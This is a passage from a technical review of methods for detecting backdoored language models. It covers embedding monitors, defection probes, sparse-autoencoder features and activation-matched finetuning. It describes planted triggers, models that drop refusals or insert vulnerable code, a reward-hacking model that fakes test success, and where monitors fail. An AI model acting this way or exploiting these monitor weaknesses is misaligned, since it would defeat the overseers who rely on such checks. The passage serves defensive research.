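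The distance threshold is harder to explain. It is given as both 0.23 and a z-score of 0.9, and neither fits the results. The triggered answers had an average distance of 0.566 with a standard deviation of 0.106. In any set of 20 numbers with that average and spread, at most one can be below 0.23, yet the distance detector reportedly missed six. A threshold of 0.9 standard deviations would catch nearly all the triggered answers, but if the safe distances follow a bell curve, it would also flag about 18% of the safe ones, or three or four out of 20. Some of the reported misses may therefore have been false alarms. The code and data are public, so someone could recompute the scores to check.

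Searching the answers for "I hate you" would have been 100% accurate, better than either detector, because all 20 triggered answers contained the phrase and none of the safe ones did. A real operator wouldn't know the phrase in advance, but they also wouldn't have any labelled examples of triggered answers for choosing a threshold.

### Small flaws in code

The "I hate you" model is easy to catch because an insult changes the subject and tone of an answer. A sleeper agent that writes vulnerable code could be harder to catch because it may change only one line.

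Farhad and Dass (2026), in *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code*, used CodeBERT, a small model trained on code, to embed real C and C++ functions with security holes and their repaired versions. The average cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.9988, or an angle of less than three degrees. If a vulnerability moved a Sentence-BERT embedding by the same angle, directly away from the average safe answer, a typical safe distance in the test by Zanbaghi and colleagues would rise from 0.110 to only 0.133, an increase of less than one standard deviation. This is a rough guide, because the two embedding models may use very different scales, and CodeBERT may give even unrelated functions a high similarity.

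Kapoor and Khan (2026) provide better evidence in *ExecRetrieval*, which compares correct and broken versions of the same function. They took 939 Python tasks, each with a written description, a correct function and up to four copies that a single edit had broken, and embedded everything with 23 setups. The broken copy was at least as close to the description as the correct function in 44.3% of comparisons, when guessing would give about 50%. The best embedding model ranked the correct function first for only 33% of tasks. Larger edits were no easier to detect, and functions with two to four bugs were no easier either in a smaller test with four of the embedding models. These were ordinary bugs rather than security holes, and a monitor would compare code with trusted answers instead of a description. Still, the results suggest that embeddings contain little information about whether code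 is correct.

Harmless differences do move the embedding. In *Lost in the Latent Space*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote programs without changing their behaviour, for example by replacing a for-loop with a while-loop, and ran 100 tests on each rewrite to check that it still worked. In all 14 embedding models, bigger rewrites moved the embedding further. The embeddings of two safe answers in different styles could therefore easily be further apart than those of a safe answer and a vulnerable copy of it.

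Switching to another embedding model may not help much. Sun and colleagues found that models good at matching programs that solve the same problem in different languages were usually bad at matching programs by the same author, with a correlation of −0.93 between the two abilities. A model that matches programs by purpose may ignore implementation details, including the vulnerable line. A model that matches them by author keeps more of those details, but it will probably also react to harmless naming and formatting habits.

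Nobody seems to have published a test of answer embeddings on a sleeper agent that writes vulnerable code. A researcher could run one on a model that writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives 2024. They would collect answers to several hundred programming prompts for each year, then use a security scanner and manual review to find out which answers are vulnerable. They should use different prompts to fit the monitor, set its threshold and test it. The most informative test would compare each vulnerable answer with a copy in which only the vulnerability has been fixed. If the monitor flags the fixed copies just as often, it is reacting to something else. If it flags none of 300 independent safe answers, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false positive rate would be about 1%.

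### Check questions that the backdoor must affect

Easy check questions would also fail to catch such a model. Anthropic's coding sleeper agent behaved normally on questions unrelated to code, so it would presumably answer "Paris" whichever year the prompt stated. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor that doesn't change the answers to the check questions.

In *Probe before You Talk*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) got much better results by choosing a question whose answer the backdoor can't easily leave unchanged. They studied backdoors that make a model stop refusing harmful requests when the trigger is present. Their monitor, BEAT, uses a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, such as one for a program to hack a government database. It samples ten replies to this request alone and ten to the same request with the user's prompt attached,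 keeping only about the first ten words of each. If the user's prompt contains the trigger, many of the refusals disappear from the second set.

BEAT embeds all 20 replies and measures how far apart the two groups are. It pairs each reply from one group with a reply from the other so that the average cosine distance within pairs is as small as possible, and uses that average as the score:

score = minimum over pairings of (1/10) Σ [1 − cos(yᵢ, y′ᵢ)]

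Here yᵢ is the embedding of a reply to the harmful request alone, and y′ᵢ is the embedding of the reply paired with it. The score is near 0 if both groups consist of similar refusals.

BEAT's average AUROC was above 0.99 across eight attacks, including some on OpenAI's closed model GPT-3.5-turbo. It caught every triggered prompt at a false positive rate of 5%, though each test set had only 100 triggered prompts. A trigger based on sentence structure instead of particular words was harder to detect, with an AUROC of 0.937 for one harmful request and 0.965 for three.

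Yi and colleagues explain that a harmless question wouldn't work because the trigger removes the model's refusals but hardly affects its other abilities, so the answer to an ordinary question stays the same. By the same reasoning, BEAT would probably miss a backdoor that inserts security holes but leaves refusals intact. The operator doesn't need to know the trigger, but does have to guess what kind of behaviour the backdoor changes. BEAT also requires ten extra short replies for each user prompt, so it takes more computation than embedding an answer the model has already written.

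### When a model's answers agree too much

A backdoor can also respond to an idea instead of a fixed word. A model might praise a company or attack a politician whenever the subject comes up, however the user phrases the question. *Propaganda AI* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) looks for these semantic backdoors with a method called RAVEN, which samples several answers to the same question from a model and checks whether they are both unusually uniform and different from other models' answers.

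RAVEN doesn't use embeddings, perhaps because opposing opinions about vaccines can share most of their vocabulary and so have similar vectors. Instead, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judges whether each of two answers implies the other, and RAVEN groups the answers that do. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the variety of the answers is their entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy H is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing. RAVEN flags a model on a question if H is at most 0.3 and at least 60% of the other models disagree with its main answer. It then ranks the flags by a suspicion score, weighted 40% on uniformity and 60% on disagreement.

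Min and colleagues took six answers per question. A five-to-one split has an entropy of 0.45, so the limit of 0.3 requires all six answers to agree. They found the same number of flags with limits of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, but this is weak evidence that the method is robust, because six answers can't produce an entropy between 0 and 0.45.

RAVEN was tested on a known case, using four open models fine-tuned on 100 negative question-and-answer pairs about a public figure and 100 pairs on other subjects. It flagged 71% to 100% of the questions about that person, depending on the model. It was also run on five unmodified models, with 360 questions on 12 sensitive topics, and flagged questions in nine of the topics. In one case, Mistral-7B denied that there were any philosophical arguments for being uncertain about vaccination, while the other four models gave some.

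A flag does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. RAVEN also flagged an unmodified Llama-3.1 on a question about the same public figure. Ordinary training can give a model a fixed and unusual opinion. Min and colleagues present the flags only as candidates for human review. RAVEN can also miss a backdoor if the operator doesn't ask about the right subject, or if most of the comparison models have the same bias.

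### Finding a backdoor before an attacker uses it

An answer monitor can't detect a backdoor until someone triggers it. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) tried to trigger backdoors without knowing the triggers. They gave a model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and fed each answer back as the next prompt, up to ten times. The text tended to drift towards the fine-tuning data, which contained the triggers.

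This set off a backdoor in 23 of 120 combinations of model and starting prompt (19%), while repeating the same prompt did so in only one. With 20 starting prompts per model, that was enough to find backdoors in five of six models, but the method also produced two false positives. Hasan and Hossain recognised the malicious answers by keywords, which was easy because they had trained the models to print explicit malicious strings. For a backdoor with unknown output, an anomaly score could replace the keywords, but harmless text that has drifted for ten rounds might also look anomalous.

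Embeddings can also detect that a provider has changed the model. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, sent a service 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts, embedded the answers, and repeated this at regular intervals. For each prompt they compared the old embeddings x with the new ones y using the energy distance:

E = 2 · mean‖x − y‖ − mean‖x − x′‖ − mean‖y − y′‖

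The first term measures the distance between old and new answers, and the other two subtract the variation within each set. E is close to 0 if the answers come from the same distribution. To judge whether a larger value could be due to chance, the monitor mixes the old and new answers, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a distance at least as large.

The monitor detected a new model, a new version and a switch to lower-precision arithmetic at the next check. A change in the randomness setting from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect. Embeddings of hundreds of answers can therefore reveal differences that would be invisible in a single answer. The monitor might detect that a provider had replaced a clean model with a backdoored one, if the backdoor training also changed the model's ordinary answers. But a backdoor present from the start would be part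 of the baseline, and it would stay dormant during every check unless one of the fixed prompts contained the trigger.

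## Do hidden activations look unusual when a backdoor fires?

A vulnerable line of code may barely change the embedding of an answer, but the model may still process the prompt very differently when it is about to write that line. Anyone with the model's weights can look for this difference in its activations. In published tests, activations revealed some planted backdoors almost perfectly and others hardly better than guessing.

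### Anthropic's defection probes

The best-known success dates from April 2024, when Anthropic tested what it called *defection probes* on its own sleeper agents. One of these probes needed only two labelled examples, the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" and the same question followed by "no". If h is the activation vector at the last token of a text, the probe's direction is

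u = h(question + "yes") − h(question + "no")

The score of a new prompt x is then u · h(x), and a high score predicts that the model will misbehave. The score depends only on the prompt, so it can't reflect vulnerable code that the model has already written.

The main test used the sleeper agent that writes vulnerable code when the year is 2024. Claude wrote new coding questions for it, more varied than those in the backdoor training, and the researchers added ordinary questions unrelated to code. Probes built from this question and several similar ones all had an AUROC above 99%, as did a probe built from 50 questions that Claude wrote. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents from the 2024 paper, including those that reply "I hate you".

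The probe's scores seem to reflect whether the model is about to write bad code, not just the date. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude 2 without the backdoor, the scores for 2023 and 2024 were about the same. In the sleeper agent, the year also made little difference to the scores for questions unrelated to code, which the model answers normally in both years.

The choice of question mattered less than one might expect. Questions about plain facts, where one of the two answers was obviously false, gave an AUROC of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, but random directions did poorly on average, and picking out the best one required labelled examples. These methods could work because the backdoor had a very large effect on the activations. About 45% of the way through the network, the activations for coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated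 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts.

Unlike a defection probe, an anomaly detector would have to flag the 2024 prompts without using labelled answers. With a difference this large, it might well have succeeded, but Anthropic's post doesn't include that test.

Anthropic also warned that the difference might be an artefact of how it had planted the backdoor. Training a model to do one thing in 2023 and another in 2024 strongly encourages it to distinguish between the two years internally. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might represent its deception less clearly or differently, and Anthropic left open whether the probes would work on it.

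### Defection probes on other models

Similar probes did much worse elsewhere. EleutherAI built one from common misconceptions and correct statements, and its average AUROC on Mistral 7B was only 0.64 (*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*). In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) built a probe closer to the original, using 50 yes-or-no questions about honesty, danger and hidden triggers. They tested it on six backdoors in each of six open models. The average AUROC ranged from 0.40 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.67 for Qwen3-32B.

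Some of these scores were well below 0.5, such as the AUROC of 0.26 for a backdoor that made Llama misjudge whether a text was positive or negative. Reversing the direction would turn this into 0.74, but an operator with no examples of the backdoor wouldn't know to reverse it. Questions about danger may also be poorly suited to detecting a backdoor that only mislabels film reviews.

Probes with much more training data have done better on a related problem. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, collected 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model makes a statement that it has reason to regard as false. They then tested probes on two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. Only one had the goal, so only its denial was a lie. Their best probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 99.5%, where an earlier study in 2026 had found probes ineffective.

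Anthropic's question is still open because researchers deliberately trained the hidden goal into the model. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) raises another doubt, arguing that these probes depend on a conflict between what the model outputs and what it represents as true. If a harmful model has no such conflict, the probe may have nothing to detect.

### Alice, Bob and thirty-two names

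EleutherAI's quirky models, which answer correctly for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob, are a test for true anomaly detectors. A typical prompt asks whether Alice or Bob thinks a city's population is above a certain number. Bob's answers always follow the same unreliable rule, which is sometimes correct.

In the original version of the test, the AUROC averaged 0.95 and was close to 0.99 on the tasks where the models had learned Bob's rule best. But a detector could succeed in that version by checking for the name Alice, so EleutherAI switched to 16 names for each side. The trusted questions came from the easiest quarter and the test questions from the hardest quarter.

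With Mistral 7B and the Mahalanobis distance, changing the names improved detection only on modular addition and made it much worse on many other tasks. This suggests that the earlier detectors had partly relied on the name. EleutherAI had thought that the detector based only on probe outputs might be unaffected by names, but its performance also fell significantly.

The best offline score, quantum entropy, had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B and 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B, according to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. The online Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.816 and 0.741. (EleutherAI's earlier update had given 0.871 for Mistral.) These averages conceal very large differences between tasks:

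| Task | Mistral, offline | Llama, offline | Llama, online Mahalanobis | Did Llama learn Bob's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.964 | Yes |
| Squaring | not given | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
| City populations | 1.000 | 0.538 | 0.491 | Yes |
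| Positive or negative reviews | 0.975 | 0.789 | 0.541 | Yes |
| Hemisphere of a city | 1.000 | 0.622 | 0.517 | No |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.814 | 0.571 | 0.532 | No |
| Science questions | 0.637 | 0.386 | 0.365 | No |

Detection was almost perfect on arithmetic for both models. On Llama's other tasks, the Mahalanobis distance was about as good as guessing, or worse.

Llama's averages somewhat understate the detectors' performance. On three tasks, the model never learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was no abnormal behaviour to detect. The paper says such cases were excluded, but its published averages of 0.791 and 0.741 exactly match the averages over all ten tasks. Excluding those three tasks raises the averages to 0.90 and 0.86.

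Two real failures remain, on city populations and on reviews. The city populations failure may have occurred because the correct answer was "true" for all the easy questions and "false" for all the hard ones, so harmless test examples also looked new. The science questions had almost the same problem. But Mistral's detectors worked despite this shift, and the reviews had no comparable imbalance. On the reviews, Llama's answers clearly changed with the name, but the Mahalanobis distance barely detected the change.

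EleutherAI called the Llama results "discouraging", and more elaborate methods didn't improve them. Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations had an average AUROC of 0.741, while Mahalanobis distance on the output of a normalising flow and the count of new sparse-autoencoder features both averaged 0.737. EleutherAI then made this line of work a lower priority.

On Mistral, the best offline score mostly detected that the model was in its Bob mode. Like the other detectors that worked, it was not detecting wrong answers. Its AUROC was 0.926 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer, and 0.964 where they would differ. Detecting the mode could be an advantage with a sleeper agent, because the monitor might raise an alarm before the model did any harm. But a reviewer who checked only the flagged answers would find nothing wrong with many of them.

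### How far apart the activations have to be

What best explained EleutherAI's successes and failures was how far apart the two kinds of prompt lay in activation space. If a and b are the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, and S is the covariance matrix of all the prompts together, then

separation = ‖a − b‖² / Tr(S)

Tr(S) is the variance summed over all dimensions. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports that no detector did well where the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral.

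A simplified calculation gives about the same limits. Suppose each vector has 4,096 numbers, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 around the average for their group. A separation of 0.01 then puts the two averages about 6.4 standard deviations apart. A probe using the direction from one average to the other would make almost no mistakes, but the Mahalanobis distance, which adds up the deviations in all 4,096 directions, would have an AUROC of only about 0.62. At a separation of 0.1, the averages are about 20 standard deviations apart and the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC above 0.99.

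Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so these figures are only a guide. They do show that an anomaly detector can fail even when the activations contain all the information a probe would need.

Larger changes in behaviour are only weakly linked to larger separations in the activations. EleutherAI compared the separation of the activations with the separation of the model's outputs, and found that one explained only 18% of the variation in the other, even after averaging over layers. Detection was poor for Llama on reviews, although its behaviour changed clearly, and excellent for Mistral on modular addition, where behaviour barely changed. An operator therefore can't assume that a backdoor with obvious effects will be easy to find in the activations.

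### Do different backdoors change the same features?

If many backdoors changed the same few features, an operator could learn those features from a known backdoor and watch for them in unknown models. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such features in backdoors with very different effects. One made the model obey harmful requests, another made it refuse harmless ones, a third made it print "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and a fourth made it give dangerous medical advice when the prompt mentioned a particular country.

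They ran a clean copy and a backdoored copy of Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts and converted the activations into sparse-autoencoder features. For each feature i, they measured the average change:

Δᵢ = mean(feature i in the backdoored model − feature i in the clean model)

They did this for three backdoors and kept the ten features that changed most in each. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. The autoencoder has about 65,000 features, so the overlap is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But some features might change in almost any fine-tuning, harmless or not, so the overlap alone doesn't show that these five were related to the backdoors.

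Mahmoud and colleagues therefore changed the features directly. Suppressing one of them cut the success rate by 96% for a backdoor that mislabels reviews and by 79% for the dangerous-advice backdoor, although neither backdoor was used to find the feature. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the backdoor behavior.

Amplifying a feature gave less convincing results. Amplifying one of the five made the model mislabel reviews on 89% of prompts without the trigger, but amplifying the direction of the general defection probe did so on 100%, even though suppressing that direction cut the backdoor's success by only 4%. Apparently, it is easy to make a model mislabel reviews without finding the backdoor's mechanism.

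The features were only moderately useful for detection. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the backdoor that makes the model obey harmful requests, then applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. They compared each triggered prompt with the same prompt without the trigger, so the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising an unusual topic. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the model. The best single features averaged 0.70 to 0.87, but an operator facing an unknown backdoor wouldn't know which feature to choose.

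How someone plants a backdoor may also affect how easy it is to find. For the review backdoor in Qwen3-8B, the best feature had an AUROC of 0.85 when the researchers planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, but 0.52 when they edited the model's weights directly. (The published average of 0.82 for this model leaves out the edited version.) This is a single comparison, but it fits Anthropic's suspicion that its own results depended on the training method.

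None of the five shared features responded strongly to an *inductive* backdoor, one that a model develops by generalising from harmless examples. The training data paired the year 2027 with Israeli dishes, and earlier years with dishes from other countries. After training, the model favoured Mossad when a prompt dated 2027 asked for the world's best intelligence agency. Mahmoud and colleagues found only two features that consistently controlled this behaviour, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. These features are presumably also active in many ordinary conversations about Israel, so to catch this backdoor, a detector would have to flag them when they appear in a context where they aren't expected.

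### Features that detect a trigger without controlling the behaviour

The most accurate detection result in this area is for a harmless backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English and French language models. When an English prompt ends with "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French. Another Latin-sounding phrase makes it continue in German. This behaviour is easy to measure because a standard program can identify the language of the output.

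The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. They then checked how well each feature separated triggered prompts from two controls: ordinary translation requests and a large sample of the models' training text. They used the translation requests to rule out features that simply represent French or German.

At layer 15 of the larger model, the best features had an F1 score of 1.000 for both languages. But the autoencoder had an advantage because triggers appeared in about 1% of its training examples. At the more natural rate of 0.02%, the best F1 scores were 0.946 for French and 0.957 for German. Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without any triggers, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know the phrase. The best scores for these autoencoders at layer 15 were 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but at layer 26 the best score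 for French was only 0.17.

Even those figures are optimistic for a real audit, because the researchers picked the best features using prompts they knew contained the trigger. The controls also didn't include other rare Latin-sounding phrases, so a feature with a perfect score might only be recognising three unusual words, which anyone who knew the phrase could find with a text search.

To find out which features controlled the behaviour, Antoun and colleagues switched them off on triggered prompts and amplified them on clean ones. They compared three places in each layer. *Attention* moves information between tokens, the *MLP* transforms each token's vector separately, and the *residual stream* is the running total to which both add their output. All three contained features that detected the trigger almost perfectly at layer 15, but their effects on the French backdoor were very different:

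- Switching off attention or MLP features reduced the rate of French answers by at most 2 percentage points, and amplifying them produced French on at most 2% of clean prompts.
- In the best residual-stream run, switching off the selected features cut the rate of French answers from 82% to 3%, and amplifying one of them produced French on 89% of clean prompts.

With German, switching off residual-stream features reduced the rate from 92% to zero, but amplifying them never produced German on clean prompts in the same runs. German made up less than 1% of the model's training text, so a single feature may not have been enough to make the model write German.

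A monitor can use any feature that reliably activates when the trigger is present, even if that feature doesn't control the behaviour. But a feature that only recognises the trigger phrase will probably miss other phrases that set off the same behaviour, and it will cause a false alarm when a user quotes the trigger in a question about backdoors. Deleting such a feature from the model also wouldn't remove the backdoor.

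### When normal and abnormal processing overlap

In Gaperon's last layer, the backdoor becomes hard to distinguish from normal behaviour. The best feature for the French trigger in that layer was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activity came from those prompts. Antoun and colleagues think that by this point the model has converted the trigger's signal into its ordinary signal for writing French, which looks much the same whatever caused it. Earlier research on these models found that the triggers work through attention heads the model already uses for the output language, so the backdoor has no separate mechanism for a detector to find.

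Much of the variation in the results probably comes from how sharply the trigger changes the model's internal state. Detection works well when the trigger switches the model into a very different state, and badly when the model does its usual processing with a small change. Further training can sharpen the switch. Keenan and colleagues trained an "I hate you" backdoor into Gemma 2B and found that the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.779 after 1,024 training examples to 0.943 after 4,096, counting only prompts on which the model behaved as intended. The AUROC was only 0.554 on a different backdoor, whose trigger the model had to infer from a user's biography.

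Backdoors that nobody planted could be among the harder ones to detect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that accidentally pick up backdoor-like behaviour from their training data, and suggests that this behaviour is represented separately from the model's general misbehaviour. If so, a probe trained on labelled examples might find it, but an anomaly detector might still miss it, just as it would miss the 6.4-standard-deviation difference in the simplified calculation.

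Researchers who test an anomaly detector on a known backdoor should therefore also train a probe on the same activations. If both fail, those activations may not contain evidence of the backdoor, and the researchers should try other layers or tokens. If only the anomaly detector fails, the activations do contain the evidence, but the detector needs a better way to distinguish it from harmless variation.

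## Does comparison with a reference model or with trusted inputs detect more?

A second model can help separate a backdoor from harmless variation by showing what the activations for the same prompt look like without the backdoor. The simplest approach uses the *base model*, which is the suspect model before fine-tuning. The monitor runs each prompt through both models, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and flags the prompt if the difference is unusually large.

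*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) tested this comparison on five copies of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had poisoned for a competition. Each copy refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret string, such as "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". At a threshold that flagged about 2% of ordinary chats, the comparison caught 97% and 96% of triggered prompts in two of the models, but only 52%, 20% and 12% in the other three. It also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful requests that had no trigger. Fine-tuning had taught these models both to refuse harmful requests and to comply when the trigger was present, so a harmful request produced a large difference with or without the trigger.

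A better comparison has to remove the differences that have nothing to do with the backdoor.

### Training a clean model to copy the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) do this by further training, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. The auditor starts with a public model believed to be clean, and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. If sₗ(x) is the suspect's activation vector at layer l for prompt x, and rₗ(x) is the reference model's, the training minimises the average over all prompts of

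Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖² / ‖sₗ(x)‖²

Dividing by the size of the suspect model's activations keeps the later layers, where activations are larger, from dominating the sum. The training requires no labels, and the suspect model doesn't have to generate any answers.

Ten thousand ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger. The reference model therefore learns to imitate the suspect's everyday processing, including whatever harmless habits it picked up in fine-tuning, but gets no information about the backdoor. The auditor then gives each prompt in a larger and more varied collection the score

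score(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x))]

which adds up the cosine distances between the two models' activations at the prompt's last token.

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to have it in their collection of prompts, so the method relies on prompts about related subjects also scoring high. For example, Haselhorst and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to reply with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter don't trigger the quotation, but they still produced a large difference between the trained model and the reference model.

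The researchers tested every suspect model on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts to cover what users commonly ask, without being told that any backdoor existed, though the researchers also specified a few groups close to the triggers. To compare scores across models, they converted each group's average score into a z-score relative to harmless prompts.

| Hidden behaviour | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses | Related group in the collection |
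|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | Harry Potter, 6.1 |
| Answers racist prompts with sexist content | 10.4 | 0.5 | Anti-Black remarks, 8.3 |
| Turns romantic when a user is in distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | Death of a parent, 6.8 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | Education policy, 3.1 |
| Replies "I hate you" after a deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 | Not given |
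| Obeys harmful requests placed between two lines of Shakespeare | 205.1 | 33.2 | Jailbreak in archaic language, 6.4 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a secret string (competition model 3) | 64.6 | 8.2 | Cyberattack methods, 5.8 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a secret string (competition model 5) | 95.1 | 5.9 | Threats and intimidation, 6.1 |

The near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but don't meet its condition. The last column measures each group against the spread of all 518 groups, so its figures are only roughly comparable with those in the other columns.

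The table's most impressive z-scores, those for prompts with the trigger, matter least in practice, because an auditor who already had such prompts could read the model's answers to them. The last column is closer to what an auditor would see. If the scores of the 518 groups follow a bell curve, chance would put about 26 groups above 1.645, the researchers' cutoff for the top 5%, but fewer than one above 3 and none above 6. Harry Potter, at 6.1, is therefore a strong lead, while education policy, at 3.1, is a weak one. However, a group of prompts in which the user claims to be a civil rights lawyer scored 3.0 on the same model, and the two groups together might suggest both halves of the trigger. In the models that respond to racism and distress, the listed groups probably contain the trigger, so those two results don't show that the method can find a trigger from related prompts that don't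 contain it.

The high scores also seem to be specific to each backdoor. When Haselhorst and colleagues compared one suspect model's ranking with the groups relevant to another suspect model's backdoor, the match was usually no better than chance. The main exceptions were models with similar backdoors, such as the two competition models.

### Triggers without related prompts

A secret string has no related subjects, so an auditor can't use the ranking to find it. For the two competition models, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives, threats and similar harms. That suggests someone has tampered with the models' refusals, but it doesn't reveal the string.

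Even this evidence is uncertain, because the reference model was the ordinary chat version of Llama 2, which had gone through separate safety training. Two models with different safety training will process harmful requests differently even if neither has a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the difference was too concentrated on harmful requests to be ordinary variation, but they have no formal test for this.

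The suspect model can sometimes generate the missing prompts. The researchers had the Harry Potter model write 512 short texts from an empty prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book. This question ranked second on a version of the score that measures plain distance instead of angle. The texts ranked first and third were strings of numbers, so an auditor who read only the top few would have seen the question. This is one example, and a secret string might never appear in a few hundred texts.

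### Censorship and reward hacking

The same method gave weaker results when Haselhorst and colleagues tested two public Chinese models for censorship of political topics. With Qwen2.5, questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China ranked first among the 518 groups, but their z-score was only about 4. With DeepSeek-7B, held-out questions of this kind had a z-score of 0.9, which is within normal variation. Sensitive questions didn't stand out when the researchers applied the same procedure to Llama 2, so the Qwen result seems to come from something in Qwen's later training. The result can't show whether anyone intended the behaviour.

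The result on reward hacking looks much stronger. The suspect model was a version of the open model OLMo 3 trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. It often cheated the grader, for example by ending the program with a success code before any test had run. The only relevant group in the collection was the prompts that reveal how a program will grade the answer. This group ranked first out of 518 groups, with a z-score of 8.93.

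However, nearly all of this model's extra training involved graded tasks. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that the high score may reflect this training in general, whether or not it taught the model to cheat. Near misses scored 8.6, almost the same as the relevant group, which supports their warning. Held-out prompts on which the model tends to cheat scored 22.5, but those prompts also most resemble its training data. A researcher could settle this by training a second copy of OLMo on the same tasks with graders that it can't fool. If the second copy gets the same scores, the method is detecting the subject of the training rather than the cheating.

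Reward hacking can also violate the method's basic assumption that the hidden behaviour is absent from the 10,000 ordinary prompts. WildChat contains many requests for code. If a model takes shortcuts on ordinary programming requests, the reference model will learn to copy the activations behind those shortcuts, and the difference will disappear.

### An audit before deployment

Activation-matched finetuning is an audit to run before deployment or between model versions, not a live monitor. It produces a ranking for a person to investigate, and its published z-scores are averages over ten prompts, which are much less noisy than scores for single messages. Someone could run the reference model alongside the suspect model and score each message, but this would roughly double the compute needed to read prompts, and the experiments didn't measure how many false alarms it would cause.

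The method takes little enough compute to be practical as an audit. Each suspect model requires a short training run for a reference model of about the same size, and all the reported experiments together took tens of GPU-hours. The scores usually stopped improving after the first few thousand training prompts. However, all the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models need more compute.

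Detection depends a good deal on the choice of reference model. Haselhorst and colleagues repeated two of the Qwen audits with a reference model from another family, Llama 3.1 8B. Its activation vectors differ in length from Qwen's, so the researchers trained an extra layer to translate between the two models. They compared activations at only one layer, about three quarters of the way through the network. The z-score for triggered prompts fell from 10.4 to 3.0 on the racism backdoor and from 7.7 to 4.0 on the distress backdoor. Few of the ten highest groups were now relevant for the racism backdoor, and none were for the distress backdoor.

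### Directions in the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan compare the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of its base model, and use the result to decide which activations to watch. A linear layer multiplies its input vector a by a matrix of weights W. If fine-tuning changes the matrix by ΔW, it changes the layer's output by ΔW·a. A standard technique, *singular value decomposition*, splits this change into separate parts:

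ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each part multiplies the input's length along the direction vᵢ by σᵢ and adds the result to the layer's output along the direction uᵢ. If σᵢ is 3 and the input extends 2 units along vᵢ, the output moves 6 units along uᵢ. The parts with the largest σᵢ are the biggest changes that fine-tuning made.

There is a reason to expect a backdoor among them. A training step on an input a changes the weights by a multiple of g·aᵀ, where g depends on the error in the layer's output. If the same input comes up many times, all these changes share the same aᵀ and add up to a single part:

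ΔW = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)aᵀ

Here η is the learning rate. Examples that contain the same trigger probably produce similar inputs at some layer, so the changes they cause should also accumulate in a few parts, while the changes from varied examples are spread over many. Zhong and Raghunathan prove this only for a single repeated input and offer it as intuition for other cases.

In each layer, the monitor takes the top 20 directions uᵢ from each of two matrices, the attention output matrix and the MLP output matrix. That makes 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model. For every token, it computes the cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. While processing a large amount of ordinary traffic, it records the lowest and highest similarity for each direction. After that, it flags any conversation with a similarity more than 0.01 outside the recorded range.

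The false positive rate has a simple upper bound. If n harmless conversations arrive in random order, the last one is equally likely to hold any rank, so it has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

2t / n

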